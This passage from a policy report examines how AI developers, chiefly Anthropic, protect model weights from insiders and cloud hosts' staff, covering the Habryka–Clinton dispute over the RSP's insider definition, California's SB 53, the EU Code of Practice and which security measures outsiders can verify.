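| Researcher whose jobs load checkpoints | Excluded | Excluded |
| Researcher who can use only a broker | Excluded, on a literal reading | Covered |
| Cloud technician who can reach the servers | Excluded, if partners' staff are insiders | Covered |
| Office employee with no access to either | Covered | Covered |

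The words "can request" cause another problem. In the invented portfolio, only 12 of the 300 researchers have temporary access to the weights after the migration. But if every researcher may apply for an exception, all 300 can request access, and the promise would cover none of them. A developer that writes its own policy can avoid this by excluding only people who currently hold an approved exception, so that its promise would cover the other 288.

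Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry than the one it claims to meet. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that the 2026 policy recommends that developers protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and that it refers to RAND's SL4. The policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it would like every developer to be required to do. Protecting weights from a chief executive means that no senior person can order an engineer to hand over a copy or alone approve a change to the broker. This requires rules that apply to executives as well as researchers, and staff who can safely refuse.

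### Whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this puts the company in breach of its own policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned in four steps:

1. The RSP promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have one.
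2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights must be in many of their data centres.
3. If a senior executive approved the theft, the company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines and alter the access records.
4. A competent team with that kind of access could extract the weights.

He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and a 6% chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. If the 6% stayed constant, the chance over five years would be about 27%. These are one person's guesses. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised in its policy, though he didn't think its choice was especially reckless.

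Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka then asked whether this meant none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

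Clinton's second reply shifted the argument from whether the protections apply in the cloud to whether they have to stop this kind of attacker. Habryka concluded that Anthropic probably counted the hosts' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. He accepted that this was consistent with the policy but thought it stretched the word "insider" too far, since most readers would take it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broad definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected.

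A second Anthropic employee defended the broad reading. They cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. They doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. They also thought the threat mattered little at the time, because ASL-3 was mainly about keeping models away from terrorists, and a large cloud company was unlikely to give terrorists a model.

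The employee later gave a narrower account. They believed that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and that the policy covered such staff. They added that this wasn't their decision and that they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners. On this account, the controls must stop a cloud technician, so the technical question matters again and Anthropic can no longer answer Habryka just by pointing to the exclusion.

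Another commenter argued that well-built clouds keep out their own staff. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no operator can log in and read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that hardware has a long history of flaws that someone with unlimited physical access can exploit. The enclave attacks of 2025 support his general point, although they also required control of the machine's operating system. Neither argument shows what the staff of a particular host could do. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs and approval for access, but it hasn't published the evidence that each partner complies.

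Habryka seems right that the wording was unclear, since even Anthropic's employees explained it in different ways. His claim that Anthropic broke its promise is weaker, because it depends on facts about the hosts' security that neither he nor the public can check. The second employee said they would push for a clarification in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 Risk Report barely changed the definition of a sophisticated insider and didn't mention partners' staff in it. The report still listed corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop.

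According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but runs behind classifiers that block more requests. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because it can carry out cyberattacks. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the classifiers, so Anthropic has to protect every server that runs the public product as carefully as those that run the restricted one.

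Anthropic is also building its own data centres, and in October 2026 it added physical security and platform security to its "leveling up" goal for this reason. Owning the buildings would make it less dependent on the hosts, but it would then have to vet and supervise the technicians itself. Whether a developer rents or owns its data centres, it can avoid a dispute like this one by naming the groups its promise covers. For a broker in a rented data centre, the policy should state whether the controls are meant to stop the host's technicians, system administrators and executives.

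### Legal duties and proposals

Anthropic (2026) calls the RSP a voluntary framework, and it has rewritten the policy several times. A law could make such promises harder to change. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. Developers choose the measures, so they can comply without a broker. But if a developer writes in its framework that researchers have no raw weight access, it has a legal reason to make that true.

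Developers who voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to harden the interfaces through which people and software reach unreleased weights, and to limit how many people have access through interfaces that aren't hardened. A broker is an obvious way to do both, but a developer could also comply by tightly controlling a smaller number of jobs that load the weights.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, or deliberate, malicious changes to them, as a "critical safety incident". The proposal is broader than SB 53, which counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The difference matters because a thief may keep stolen weights for months before using them, and investigators may never link a later attack to the theft.

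Anthropic's clause on weights covers copying and sabotage, but not an employee who secretly runs the model on the company's own machines. It also would not clearly cover a researcher who trains an unrecorded version without meaning any harm. To address those risks, a regulator would have to ask for records of use and training as well as reports of theft.

### What outsiders can check

The table shows Anthropic's published position on each measure. A "practice" is something the company says it already does, a "goal" is something it plans to do, and an "idea" is something it has only considered.

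| Measure | Anthropic's position | Status | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Temporary permissions that expire automatically | Practice | The rule, but not the number of people |
| Approval by two people | Required when an employee needs the weights | Practice | Anthropic's description of the process |
| Hardened systems around the weights | Egress limits, approved devices and approved networks | Practice | The types of control, but not their settings |
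| Research tools without weight access | Part of the plan from October 2024 | Non-binding goal | The plan, but not how many researchers use such tools |
| Isolated environments | Prototypes built, with inference to follow | Goal | Later updates to the roadmap |
| Enclaves | A published design for inference, and a possible study for all research | Goal for inference, idea for research | The design, but not where Anthropic uses it |
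| API-only research | A candidate pilot that Anthropic didn't choose in April 2026 | Idea | That Anthropic considered it |

Announcing these measures does not by itself bind Anthropic to them, but SB 53 could make a measure binding if the company includes it in the framework it publishes under that law. The measures Anthropic already uses mostly control who may read the weights and from where. As far as is publicly known, the measures that would let researchers work without reading the weights are still goals or ideas.

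OpenAI's accounts of its changes in the summer of 2026 also leave open whether an ordinary research job can still load a frontier model.

Either company could answer the question without helping an attacker much. It could publish the number of people and programs with standing read access, rounded to the nearest ten, and the share of research computing that runs under credentials that can read weights. Neither figure reveals where the weights are or how to reach them. An attacker might learn that the group is small, but would still have to find out who is in it.

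An outsider with more access could check such figures directly. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support this work, including what access evaluators need and how to protect their independence. An evaluator given an ordinary research credential could test whether a research job can read a frontier checkpoint.
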